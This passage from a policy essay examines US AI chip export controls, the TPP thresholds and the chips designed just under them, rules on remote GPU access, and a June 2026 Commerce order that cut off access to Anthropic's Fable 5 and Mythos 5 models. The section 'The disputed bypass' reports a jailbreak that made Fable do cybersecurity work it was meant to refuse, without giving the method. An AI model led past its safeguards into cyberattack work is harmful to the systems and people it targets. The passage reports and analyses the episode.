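Revenue is an odd measure of a developer's size. A start-up with $2 billion from investors and nothing to sell yet counts as small, even if it trains one of the most capable models in the world. Stanford takes in several billion dollars a year, so it would probably count as large if it ever trained a model above the threshold. The revenue condition protects ordinary start-ups and students very strongly, but it is a weaker guide to which developers could do the most damage.

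Legislators in New York and Illinois took up similar measures, the RAISE Act and SB 315. The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, was closer to SB 1047 than to SB 53. Its threshold combined 10^26 operations with $100 million in computing costs, and it prohibited large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It exempted academic research at accredited universities. It also covered models distilled from a frontier model at a cost of more than $5 million, which neither Californian text did. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to amend it along the lines of SB 53, with a $500 million revenue condition and no ban on release. The amended law takes effect in January 2027 and is stricter than California's in places. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days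 in California, and a repeated violation can cost them $3 million.

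## US export controls on AI chips

Unlike the American state laws and the European Act, American export controls limit who may buy a chip, so they are the best test of the claim that governments are banning general-purpose hardware. The Commerce Department has required a licence to send the fastest AI chips to China since October 2022, and it has revised the rules several times as chipmakers designed products to fall just outside them.

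### The rule of October 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) covered a chip only if it both calculated quickly and exchanged data quickly with other chips. BIS measured calculation speed by multiplying a chip's operations per second, in trillions, by the bit length of the numbers it handled, and set the threshold at 4,800. Chips can process shorter numbers faster, and multiplying by bit length roughly cancels that advantage. In the rule's example, 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers and 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers both score 4,800.

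The threshold for data exchange was 600 gigabytes per second. Developers split the training of a large model among thousands of chips, which must constantly share their results, so a chip with slow links is much less useful for that work. Nvidia's A100, then its older data-centre chip, was almost exactly at both thresholds, with a score of 312 × 16 = 4,992 and links of 600 gigabytes per second.

BIS justified the rule by writing that China was using advanced chips and supercomputers to design nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, speed up military decisions, run autonomous systems and monitor its own citizens. But the licence requirement covered every buyer in China, including game studios and hospitals. BIS argued that China deliberately mixes civilian and military industry, which makes it hard to tell where a product will end up. That difficulty is real, and because of it the rule restricts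 many people who have nothing to do with weapons.

Officials would review most applications under a "presumption of denial", so an exporter could expect a refusal unless it gave a strong reason for approval. This made the licence requirement close to a prohibition for most Chinese buyers. The new chip controls applied to shipments but not to deemed exports, in which technology is shared with a foreign national inside the United States, so an American company needed no new licence to let a Chinese engineer on its staff work with the technology.

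Nvidia soon sold China the A800 and H800, versions of the A100 and H100 with slower links between chips. The H800 calculated as fast as the H100 and scored more than three times the 4,800 threshold, but it needed no licence under the chip rule because its links ran at only 400 gigabytes per second. DeepSeek reported training its V3 model on about 2,000 H800s.

### Total processing performance

In October 2023 BIS dropped the condition on data exchange. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that this was the condition around which Nvidia had designed its Chinese chips. The new rule used two numbers:

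total processing performance (TPP) = trillions of operations per second × bit length

performance density = TPP ÷ chip area in square millimetres

An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. Nvidia also advertises twice that speed for calculations in which the chip can skip zeros, but the rules have excluded that figure since 2022.

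Any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more now needed a licence. Export Compliance Daily lists the other thresholds, which also depend on density. A chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 fell into the same group if its density was at least 5.92. A second, less strictly controlled group covered chips with either a TPP between 2,400 and 4,800 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2.

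BIS added density because a manufacturer could otherwise have split one powerful design into several small chips, each with a TPP below 4,800, and let the customer join them up again. The density thresholds make that expensive. To avoid both groups, a data-centre chip with a TPP just under 4,800 would need an area of about 3,000 square millimetres (4,800 ÷ 1.6), more than three times that of the largest single chip that standard factory equipment can print.

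Nvidia found the remaining gaps in the rules within weeks. Tom's Hardware's *No, Nvidia Isn't Breaking GPU Sanctions Against China, Says Analyst* gives figures for three data-centre chips that Nvidia reportedly planned for China. The H20 had a TPP of 2,368 and a density of 2.9, just below the thresholds of 2,400 and 3.2. The L20's density was 3.13, also just below 3.2. The L2 had a TPP of 1,544, below the 1,600 at which the density limits start to apply.

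| Chip | Sold for | TPP | Density | Licence for China under the 2022 chip rule | Under the 2023 chip rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | Data centres | 4,992 | 6.0 | Yes | Yes |
| H100 | Data centres | 15,832 | 19.4 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | Data centres | 15,832 | 19.4 | No | Yes |
| RTX 4090 | Gaming | 5,285 | 8.7 | No | Yes, or advance notice |
| RTX 4090D | Gaming | 4,707 | 7.7 | Not yet on sale | No |
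| H20 | Data centres | 2,368 | 2.9 | Not yet on sale | No, until April 2025 |

The 2023 rule also extended the controls to more countries. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) counts 43, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added to stop Chinese buyers from getting chips through third countries. For most of them, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) set a presumption of approval, the reverse of the policy for China. The presumption did not apply if the buyer or its parent company had its headquarters in China or another country under an American arms embargo, so a Chinese company's branch in Vietnam could expect a refusal even though a hospital there could expect to get its chips after some paperwork.

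Companies complained about that paperwork. One commenter told BIS that only a small group of specialists could understand the 2022 rule, and that smaller firms would refuse lawful sales out of caution. BIS denied that the rule was so hard to understand, but simplified the calculation. Such caution is hard to measure because nobody records the lawful sales that exporters decline to make.

### The RTX 4090

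The RTX 4090 is a graphics card for video games that Nvidia released in October 2022 at a list price of $1,599. It performs about 660.6 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of about 5,285. The 2022 rule did not cover it because it has no fast links to other chips. When BIS removed the requirement for fast links, the card's TPP alone was enough to bring it under the controls. Mui's *U.S. Blocks Export of Even More NVIDIA GPUs to China* reproduces Nvidia's list of the affected chips, which includes the RTX 4090, A100 and H100.

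The restriction on the RTX 4090 is the best evidence for the hardware claim, because it covered a consumer product that most buyers wanted for games. Officials had some reason to worry. Three RTX 4090s have about the same total processing performance (TPP) as one H100, and together they cost less than $5,000 when an H100 cost roughly $30,000. According to press reports in late 2023, Chinese workshops were stripping the cards and rebuilding them for AI servers. But a 4090 has much less memory than an H100, and its slow connections to other chips make it a poor choice for training a frontier model. CSET concludes that the 2023 rule covered more than the chips needed for such training.

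BIS treated gaming cards more leniently than data-centre chips. A chip neither designed nor marketed for data centres was exempt from the density thresholds, and it needed no licence under the rule if its TPP was below 4,800. Above 4,800, a new exception let the exporter notify BIS before shipping to China instead of applying for a licence. Nvidia instead designed a slower card, the RTX 4090D, with about 11% fewer processing cores than the RTX 4090 and a TPP of about 4,707 (588.4 × 8). Its density of 7.7 would have brought a data-centre chip under the controls, but as a gaming card it was exempt. PC Gamer's *US Gov sanctions won't impact Nvidia's RTX 4090D shipping to China* reported that the card remained outside the controls, and early reviews found it about 5% slower in games.

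The export controls did not limit how many RTX 4090s a gamer in Texas or Berlin could buy. A gamer in Shanghai could no longer count on finding a new 4090 in a shop, but he could keep one he already owned and use it for anything, including training a model, or he could buy a 4090D. This was a real restriction on an ordinary consumer, and its practical effect was the loss of about a tenth of one card's processing power.

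The fixed line will cause more trouble as gaming cards improve. The RTX 5090, which Nvidia released in January 2025, has a TPP of about 6,700, and mid-priced cards will eventually cross the line too if BIS never raises it. General-purpose processors, the main chips in ordinary computers and servers, may have the same problem. BIS left them off its list of example chips in 2022, but CSET's *A Growing Yard* argues that the controls cover some of them anyway, and notes that their makers often don't publish the speed figure the rule depends on. The claim that these rules ban hardware is a weak description of what they cover now, but it is a fair warning about what they would cover in ten years if nobody revised them.

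### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required a licence for advanced AI chips almost everywhere. Mondaq's *US Department Of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025) describes its three groups of countries. Eighteen allies, including Britain, Japan and Germany, could receive unlimited quantities. China and the other countries under arms embargoes faced a presumption of denial. Every other country got a default allocation of 790 million TPP, and could obtain up to twice that by making security commitments to the United States. The default comes to about 50,000 H100s:

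790,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 49,900

The rule, known as the AI Diffusion Rule, also controlled the weights of the most advanced closed models. It made a generous exception for small chip orders. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025), each final recipient outside the embargoed countries could get up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without drawing on the national allocation.

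Nvidia objected at once. Ned Finkle, its vice-president for government affairs, wrote that the rule would control technology already common in mainstream gaming PCs and consumer hardware. He was right that the TPP threshold already covered a gaming card. But the limit of 26.9 million TPP equals about 5,000 RTX 4090s, so no gamer in India or Brazil would have approached it. The rule mattered far more to governments and cloud companies that wanted to build very large data centres, many of which were Nvidia's customers.

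Switzerland and Poland were among the friendly countries left off the list of eighteen. Their complaint was stronger than Nvidia's, because the allocation would have capped their data centres even though no one had suggested they were helping China. In May 2025, days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it wouldn't enforce the rule. BIS formally removed it in November 2026.

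### The H20 and the H200

The H20 complied with the 2023 limits, but those limits covered only calculation speed. The H20 could read its memory at 4 terabytes per second, somewhat faster than an H100. When a finished model answers a question, the chip reads the model's weights from memory again and again, which often takes longer than the arithmetic. The H20 was therefore weak for training but good for running models. Running models became more valuable once developers learned to improve answers by letting models reason for longer.

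In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell its H20 chip to China. In July the government said it would grant the licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give it 15% of the revenue from those sales. Chinese officials then discouraged the country's companies from buying the chip.

In December 2025, President Trump went much further and allowed sales of the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with the government to receive 25% of the revenue. The H200 has more memory than the H100 and the same TPP, which is more than six times that of the H20. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers. Tencent was to get 150,000 of them and Alibaba 75,000, though the Pentagon now lists both as Chinese military companies. Nvidia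 and AMD had not delivered any of these chips by 11 May, and Nvidia says it has since stopped sending H200s to China.

These reversals undermine the official justification more than they support the claim of a hardware ban. If the H20 was too dangerous to sell to China in April, a 15% payment didn't make it safe in August. A defender could say that the government was weighing security against American sales and jobs, as export policy always does. Still, companies can't easily plan data centres around a rule that changes every few months, and officials who refuse a licence on security grounds will be less convincing after the government has sold permission for a better chip.

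### Rented computing

The controls restricted where chips could be exported, but largely not who could use them. A Chinese company that couldn't import an H100 could rent one in Malaysia over the internet. BIS had advised that a cloud company providing computing power was not exporting anything, because no goods, software or technology went to the customer. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became regular top-ten importers of AI chips as data centres there took on this business.

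On 16 November 2026 BIS released an interim rule to stop it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that anyone who supplies advanced chips to a data centre abroad needs a licence if he knows that it will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies based in China or another embargoed country, or to their foreign subsidiaries. That is about 760 H100s:

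12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758

At $1.80 an hour each, renting that many costs about $12 million a year. At the useful speed assumed earlier for an H100, they would take just over a year to reach 10^25 FLOP and more than ten years to reach 10^26. The threshold is therefore far more than a student or a small laboratory rents, but far less than a modern frontier training cluster. However, the limit applies to the data centre, not to each customer. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS counts what all the restricted companies receive there together, and it adds up the capacity of separate sites that operate as one. A Chinese start-up that wants eight chips could therefore be turned away if ByteDance already rents thousands in the same building.

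The rule also imposes duties on data centres that had no part in importing the chips. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that chips already installed abroad can require a licence if the operator starts renting them to Chinese companies. Suppliers must find out whether a data centre checks who owns its customers, and treat a refusal to answer as a warning sign. No earlier American chip rule went so far in controlling what a lawful owner does with hardware after buying it, so the claim that compute limits ban hardware is stronger here than it was against a limit on shipments. The operator can still use the chips for anyone outside the restricted group, and the rule does not require every chip to be registered, whereas a draft treaty on AI would require that worldwide.

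A separate part of the rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever will use them, because officials think smugglers are likely to divert chips from there. Buyers with American headquarters or an American parent company are exempt if the supplier reports the shipments every month. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, where the exemption covers only certain approved companies. A Malaysian cloud company therefore has to wait for a licence that an American competitor operating in Malaysia doesn't need. This difference gives the competition claim some force, whatever the security reasons for it.

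The other exemption is for computing used only in commercial recommender systems, which choose the videos or products that an app displays. TikTok's owner, ByteDance, needs a lot of this computing. The exemption doesn't cover systems that generate new content, but the same chips can rank videos or train a language model, so BIS would have to detect any switch from one to the other. ChinaTalk also reports that the rule doesn't yet cover data centres inside the United States, so a Chinese company may still be able to rent the same chips there.

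WilmerHale doubts that Congress has given BIS the power to regulate computing as a service. BIS itself supported a bill to expand its authority in this area, but the bill hasn't passed. The agency now says that part of the ban has applied since 2023, with exporters needing a licence if a Chinese company was to use more than half of a data centre's computing. It advises companies that broke this requirement to report themselves. A Malaysian operator that relied on the earlier advice about cloud services would have good reason to feel cheated, and a court may have to decide which reading is right.

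The rule took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have until mid-February to get a licence, which officials will decide on case by case. Congress may go further, since Lau and colleagues report support from both parties for adding chip restrictions to the annual defence bill. One proposal, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would permanently ban selling China the most advanced chips or giving it remote access to them.

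### Smuggling, renting and China's supply

Chips have reached China despite the controls, though nobody knows how many. The best-known case is Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data-centre company that bought at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips, according to ChinaTalk. The Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026) reports that the company is suspected of diverting advanced chips to China. It is under criminal investigation, and on 23 November the Commerce Department put it on the Entity List, a register of foreign companies that exporters need special permission to sell to. Commerce agents had investigated Megaspeed for months before the case passed to the Justice Department in late 2025, so the government was slow to act on its suspicions.

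Legal renting may matter as much as smuggling. ChinaTalk estimates that rented chips abroad make up about a fifth of China's AI computing, and a third of what is suitable for training the most advanced models, or roughly the processing power of 1.2 million H100 chips. In October the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, put the rented share of all China's computing at 24% by the end of 2026 and 31% a year later, according to UA.News' *US tightens oversight of remote access to AI chips*. The two estimates for 2026 are close, but neither is a direct count. ChinaTalk estimated more than a third in April, then lowered the figure to a fifth after building a new model.

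Three sites in the Malaysian state of Johor hold about 94% of the known overseas computing at sites linked to Chinese tenants, according to ChinaTalk's count of data from the research group Epoch AI. An inspector could visit all three in a day, which counts against Andreessen's argument that effective control would need agents hunting for rogue GPUs around the world. Smuggled chips, however, are much harder to find.

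ChinaTalk, which strongly supports the new rule, estimates that every ten percentage points of China's rented computing the rule stops would delay China's frontier computing by a little more than a month by the end of 2028. Stopping half of it would cause a delay of five or six months. The estimate covers installed chips, not the quality of models, which Chinese companies can improve by distilling American ones or perhaps by stealing weights. The rule's effect also depends heavily on how many licences BIS grants. If all the chips BIS approved for China by May had been delivered, and all had been H200s, they would have replaced nearly three-quarters of the rented supply that the November rule is meant to restrict.

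Some effects appeared before anyone enforced the rule. In early November Oracle cancelled a reported lease of 100,000 chips to Tencent after American officials raised concerns. The rule also made it harder for Chinese chip designers to show foreign manufacturers that their products aren't AI chips, and two of them, Taiwan's TSMC and Korea's Samsung, began to pause deliveries, including to the phone maker Xiaomi. ChinaTalk expects most phone chips to get approval eventually, but for now a measure aimed at AI data centres is delaying parts for mobile phones, which is the sort of damage the hardware claim predicts.

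### Whether controls speed up Chinese chips

Opponents also argue that the controls defeat themselves by giving Chinese chipmakers a protected market. A member of Congress sent BIS an early version of this argument from a constituent, who was sure that foreign products, including Chinese ones, would replace the American goods that the 2022 rule kept out. BIS replied that it shared the concern about restricting American companies alone. In May 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the controls a failure. He said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from nearly 95% to 50% in about four years and that the restrictions had spurred Chinese competitors on. Nvidia stood to gain from looser rules, but the argument makes sense, because a Chinese developer that can't buy Nvidia chips has to buy chips from Huawei or another domestic maker and adapt its software to them.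 The maker can then use the revenue to improve its next chip.

Supporters of the controls reply that China was already trying to replace foreign chips. It set up a national fund for its chip industry in 2014, eight years before the first of these rules. The 2022 rule also restricted the machines that factories use to make advanced chips, which made it harder for Chinese companies to supply the customers they gained. Chinese officials discouraged purchases of the H20 when it became available again, which suggests that lifting the controls wouldn't simply restore the old market. An opponent could answer that those officials had learned from the controls not to depend on American suppliers.

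The behaviour of Chinese AI companies is better evidence about the present. ByteDance and Alibaba applied for 1.12 million H200s for data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, and BIS returned the applications without a decision. The companies would be unlikely to ask for so many if domestic chips were as good and as plentiful. Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, found signs that four Chinese laboratories had used Blackwell chips, Nvidia's generation after the H100, for six leading models. The laboratories could have obtained those chips only by renting or smuggling them. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that his company's problem had never been money but the embargo on advanced chips.

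The controls have made computing scarcer for Chinese developers, so they have not been futile over the last few years. Whether they will help in the longer term is harder to settle. A delay of several months matters a lot if the next two years of AI development are decisive, but much less if the competition lasts for decades, by which time Huawei may be selling chips to the rest of the world.

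## The June 2026 export order on Anthropic's models

American export rules had restricted the chips that train and run AI models since 2022. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used the same regulations to restrict access to two finished models, which the National Law Review (2026) calls the first known case of its kind. The restriction lasted eighteen days and caused every customer, American or foreign, to lose access to at least one of the models.

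### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both ran on the same underlying model. Fable was for the general public and had safeguards against its use in hacking. Mythos lacked some of those safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to selected customers.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary. Its main sentence, quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), required the company to get an individual licence before exporting or transferring either model to any destination, or to any "foreign person" wherever located. That term covers anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, as well as companies incorporated abroad. The requirement applied to a customer in Toronto, a French student in Boston and Anthropic's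 own engineers on work visas. Lutnick set no end date and threatened criminal and civil penalties.

Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so that evening it switched off both models for everyone. Its older models stayed available. The letter didn't require Anthropic to cut off Americans, and *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) notes in passing that a complete shutdown may also have served a political purpose. But the company said Fable had hundreds of millions of users, and it faced prosecution if it gave access to any the order barred, so it's hard to see what else it could have done that night.

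On 26 June Lutnick let a list of organisations use Mythos 5 without a licence, and extended the exemption to their foreign employees and Anthropic's. According to a law firm's analysis on Mondaq (2026), Anthropic described the recipients as American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. Fable remained unavailable, so the model with fewer safeguards came back first. This makes sense if officials worried mainly about who was using it, since they could vet a short list of organisations but not the general public.

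Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. He cited a new evaluation of the risk that the models could be diverted to the wrong users, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026). DW reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks proactively and to cooperate with the government. According to Fortune (2026), Lutnick also wrote that the two sides had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, which could mean almost anything.

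### The disputed bypass

Lutnick's first letter gave no details of the threat. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same evening, said the company believed officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards, that made Fable do cybersecurity work it was supposed to refuse. Anthropic said it had reviewed a demonstration that found only a few minor, already known software flaws, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws without any bypass.

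David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, gave a different account, which *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises. He said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated the jailbreak, and that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model. According to Sacks, the company refused, so officials turned to export controls as a last resort. He described the result of the jailbreak as a working cyber weapon. Press reports identified the partner as Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing.

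Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, gave the fullest official account at a House hearing in July. He wouldn't confirm reports that Amazon's chief executive had alerted the White House. "It wasn't based on a phone call", he said, according to S&P Global (2026). He said the government had itself assessed the risks of the model's spread, and pointed to a testing centre elsewhere in the Commerce Department.

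Some of the other claims are poorly supported. According to one report, officials feared that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might copy its abilities. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, warns that this account has a single source and that Anthropic says nobody raised the matter with it. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable before its release and approved it, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). That claim also comes from one unnamed person, who is on the company's side.

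More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including some at Nvidia and Adobe, backed Anthropic in an open letter on 14 June. They wanted the models back for defensive work, so they weren't neutral, but they were well placed to judge whether the flaws were minor. The government also didn't restrict GPT-5.5. If that model could do what the demonstration showed, restricting Fable kept very little from a foreign intelligence service. Officials may have had evidence of something worse, but they haven't made it public.

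Even with all the evidence, people could disagree about which test to apply. Hoefer distinguishes restricting a model only if it lets adversaries do something they couldn't already do from restricting any model with a dangerous ability, however common that ability is. Anthropic's defence works only under the first test. Hoefer thinks critics underrate the second, because nobody can take back an ability once it has spread, and a government that waits for proof may act too late. But the second test would cover nearly every frontier model, and if the government used it in June, it applied it to only one company.

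Anthropic was already in a fight with the administration. Earlier in the year it had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had put it on a national security blacklist. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order. These events don't prove the order was retaliation, but a published standard would have made that suspicion much easier to dismiss.

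### Two legal grounds

Lutnick relied on two provisions. One, Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before.

The other was section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations, the rules that also govern chips. It lets BIS inform a company that a particular export needs a licence because of an unacceptable risk that the item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Lawyers call such a notice an "is informed" letter. It takes effect at once, without public comment, and the government doesn't publish it. The department has often sent chip companies similar letters about particular customers in China,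 according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, but a letter covering every foreigner was unprecedented.

The second provision is a poor fit for so broad an order, because a rule about Chinese and Russian military intelligence doesn't obviously support a licence requirement for a Danish accountant. Officials could reply that spies open accounts under false names, often through friendly countries, so a narrower order would miss them. BIS defends its chip controls on China on similar grounds, but in June the department extended this suspicion to buyers in every country.

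On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick whether he had followed the interagency process, with public notice, that section 4817 requires before officials identify a technology as "emerging". Rep. Liccardo's office published their letter as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). Kessler told the July hearing that there had been no interagency review and that an "is informed" letter didn't need one. That may be right for section 744.22, but it doesn't explain how the department could use section 4817 without the process the members described.

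### Whether access is an export

The hardest legal question is what Anthropic would have been exporting. When someone in Canada types a question to Fable, the model runs on Anthropic's servers and sends back a reply. The weights stay on the servers, so only text crosses the border. BIS's later rule on rented computing at least concerned chips located abroad.

Rozenshtein distinguishes three things that the government might control. The weights are the easiest to fit into export law, because they are the technology itself. A control on the weights would affect foreign employees who handle them at Anthropic, but not ordinary users, who never receive them. Rozenshtein points out that those employees could include the researchers best able to fix the problem.

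The model's answers are another possibility. The regulations define technology as information needed to develop, produce or use other items, and some of those items are tools for cyberattacks. An answer that helped someone build such a tool might count as controlled technology, and the user would clearly have received it. This theory matches what officials said they feared. But Lutnick's letter named the two models, not any kind of answer, and didn't identify the controlled items that the answers might help to build. A letter based on this theory could have been far narrower, because most of what people ask a model has nothing to do with cyberattacks.

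The letter restricted access itself, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that the regulations allow this. Inside the United States, a deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code to a foreign person. When BIS revised its definitions in 2016, it explained that potential access to technology isn't a release, because it doesn't reveal the technology. A Fable user sees neither the weights nor the code. BIS also advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that cloud services aren't exports. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been largely unnecessary if the department already had that power.

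The government's best reply is that a foreign laboratory that asks enough questions can gain much of a model's ability through distillation, without receiving its weights. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories of doing this. But the *Harvard Law Review* essay compares distillation to working backwards from object code to source code, which engineers can sometimes do, yet the deemed-export rule leaves object code out. If the possibility of recovering source code doesn't make sharing object code a release, the possibility of distillation probably shouldn't make a chat with Fable one. A rule aimed at distillation could instead limit how many questions a customer may ask, since an ordinary request, such as fixing a spreadsheet, doesn't let anyone copy a model.

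Published software is also mostly outside the export rules, and *Harvard Law Review* argues that Anthropic could plausibly have relied on that. Ordinary use of Fable was an export only if it released the model's technology, and in that case Anthropic had released it to nearly anyone who wanted an account, which starts to look like publication. Officials could respond that Anthropic restricts who may subscribe and what they may do with the answers, so it never made Fable available without restriction. That response is fair for Fable and stronger for Mythos, which the public couldn't use at all.

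No court settled any of this. The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion LegalTech, an American company with developers in Canada, sued on 23 June. Legion was building Fable into its legal software, and it argued that no existing export classification covers access to a model in the cloud. The Export Control Reform Act exempts the department's decisions from the usual law for challenging federal agencies, so Legion would probably have had to show that officials had acted entirely outside their powers. It dropped the case once access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from Spencer Fane, Legion's own lawyers. In the *Progressive* case, too, the restriction was gone before an appeals court could examine it.

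### The earlier control on weights

An earlier government control on AI models had clearer limits. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 added an entry to the export list for the weights of models trained with at least 10^26 operations. It exempted models whose weights the developer had published. Reddie's practical reason for the exemption is that nobody can contain a file after its release.

Under that rule, a developer could work out whether it needed a licence by adding up its training compute. It could also avoid the control entirely by publishing its weights. Exempting published weights created a strange incentive for a security rule, because it treated the riskiest kind of release most leniently, but it kept the government from licensing publication. The June letter contained no threshold, so a rival developer could not have told from it whether its own next model would face a similar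 order.

The 2025 rule also differed from the letter in restricting only where a model's weights could go. Under that rule, a customer in Brazil could keep using a controlled model over the internet while the weights stayed in Virginia, but the letter ended such access to the two models it covered. The Trump administration had shelved the Diffusion Rule in May 2025, complaining that it would have stifled innovation, and thirteen months later it imposed a much broader restriction on these two models. Enforcing the old rule would not have addressed the administration's stated worry about jailbreaks, though, because a jailbreak works through ordinary access and doesn't require moving the weights.

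### Speech without publication

While the models were still off, EFF argued that restricting access to them raises the same constitutional concerns as the old restrictions on encryption. EFF had helped bring the *Bernstein* case and saw the June order as a return to the policy it had fought then. It argued that people need good software to speak and organise, so a government that takes away the best tools also limits expression. It also argued that export controls invite abuse, especially when officials impose them on one company without clear standards.

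The comparison is weaker on the first point. Bernstein and Junger needed a licence to publish their own code. In June 2026 customers lost a commercial service, but the government kept nothing from being published. Anthropic had never published or proposed to publish either model's weights, and the letter didn't stop its researchers from writing papers about how the models worked. A professor could still teach the mathematics behind them to foreign students.

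But that service mostly produces text, and the First Amendment protects readers as well as writers. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that required Americans to return a card before the post office would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. An American cut off from Fable could argue that the government had blocked his access to information he wanted. He would have to persuade a court that a model's answers are speech, which is far from settled, and that the government was responsible for a shutdown it hadn't strictly ordered. Foreigners living in the United States could bring a more direct claim, since they have First Amendment rights and the letter named them. Foreigners abroad generally don't have those rights.

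EFF's second point is much stronger. The June order had much the same defects that the appeals judges found in *Bernstein*. Lutnick's letter gave no criteria for getting a licence and ran until further notice, and the 2018 Act sharply limits review by judges. Those defects would matter most to a court that had first accepted that speech was at stake, but they also bear on whether the order was fair.

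The measure was a letter from a cabinet secretary to one company, though EFF and a headline in TechRadar's *'Way out of line'* call it an executive order. EFF understates its own complaint by calling it that, because a president signs an executive order and the government publishes it, whereas this letter became public only when Bloomberg obtained a copy.

### The voluntary review

The executive order that Trump did sign that month took nearly the opposite approach. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), dated 2 June, told agencies to design a voluntary system for developers to show the government their models. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models had advanced enough cyber abilities to be "covered frontier models". Developers could give officials access to such a model for up to 30 days before sharing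 it with other trusted partners, whom the developers and the government would choose together. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the White House had abruptly postponed a nearly identical draft in late May.

The order uses tests of what a model can do, which many critics of compute thresholds have asked for. It also shows a drawback of that approach. The new tests are classified, so a developer learns the limit only if officials choose to share it.

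Section 3(c) of the 2 June order states that nothing in that part of the order authorises mandatory licensing for the development, publication or release of AI models. Ten days later, a letter from Lutnick required Anthropic to get a licence. A company that had read section 3(c) as a promise would have been badly misled, but the letter didn't break the order, because section 5 preserves every agency's existing legal powers and Lutnick relied on those. Anthropic hadn't skipped the new review either, since agencies had until 1 August to set it up.

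The letter also put pressure on developers to take part in voluntary review. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 first to a short list of government-approved partners, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. OpenAI said it did so at the government's request and called it a short-term step. At the July hearing, a congressman asked Kessler how the government could make the next developer come forward. Kessler answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they didn't follow the order's process. A developer that has watched a competitor lose its best product overnight will probably submit its next model for review, even if section 3(c) calls the review voluntary.

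Anthropic wrote in its statement that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for such a power in an essay days before the letter arrived, with assessments by outside experts and protections against political favouritism. Such a law would restrict developers more than California's SB 53 does, and it could have kept Fable off the market for much longer than eighteen days. It would also have required the Commerce Department to show its evidence and apply the same test to GPT-5.5.

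Such a process takes time, and officials who believed on a Friday afternoon that a cyber weapon was loose wouldn't want to wait for it. Congress could therefore allow a short emergency order that lapses unless the government justifies it to a judge. Kessler told the House committee that he expected more rules on the release of frontier models but didn't think more regulation "equates to more national security".

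## A draft treaty's limits on chips and training

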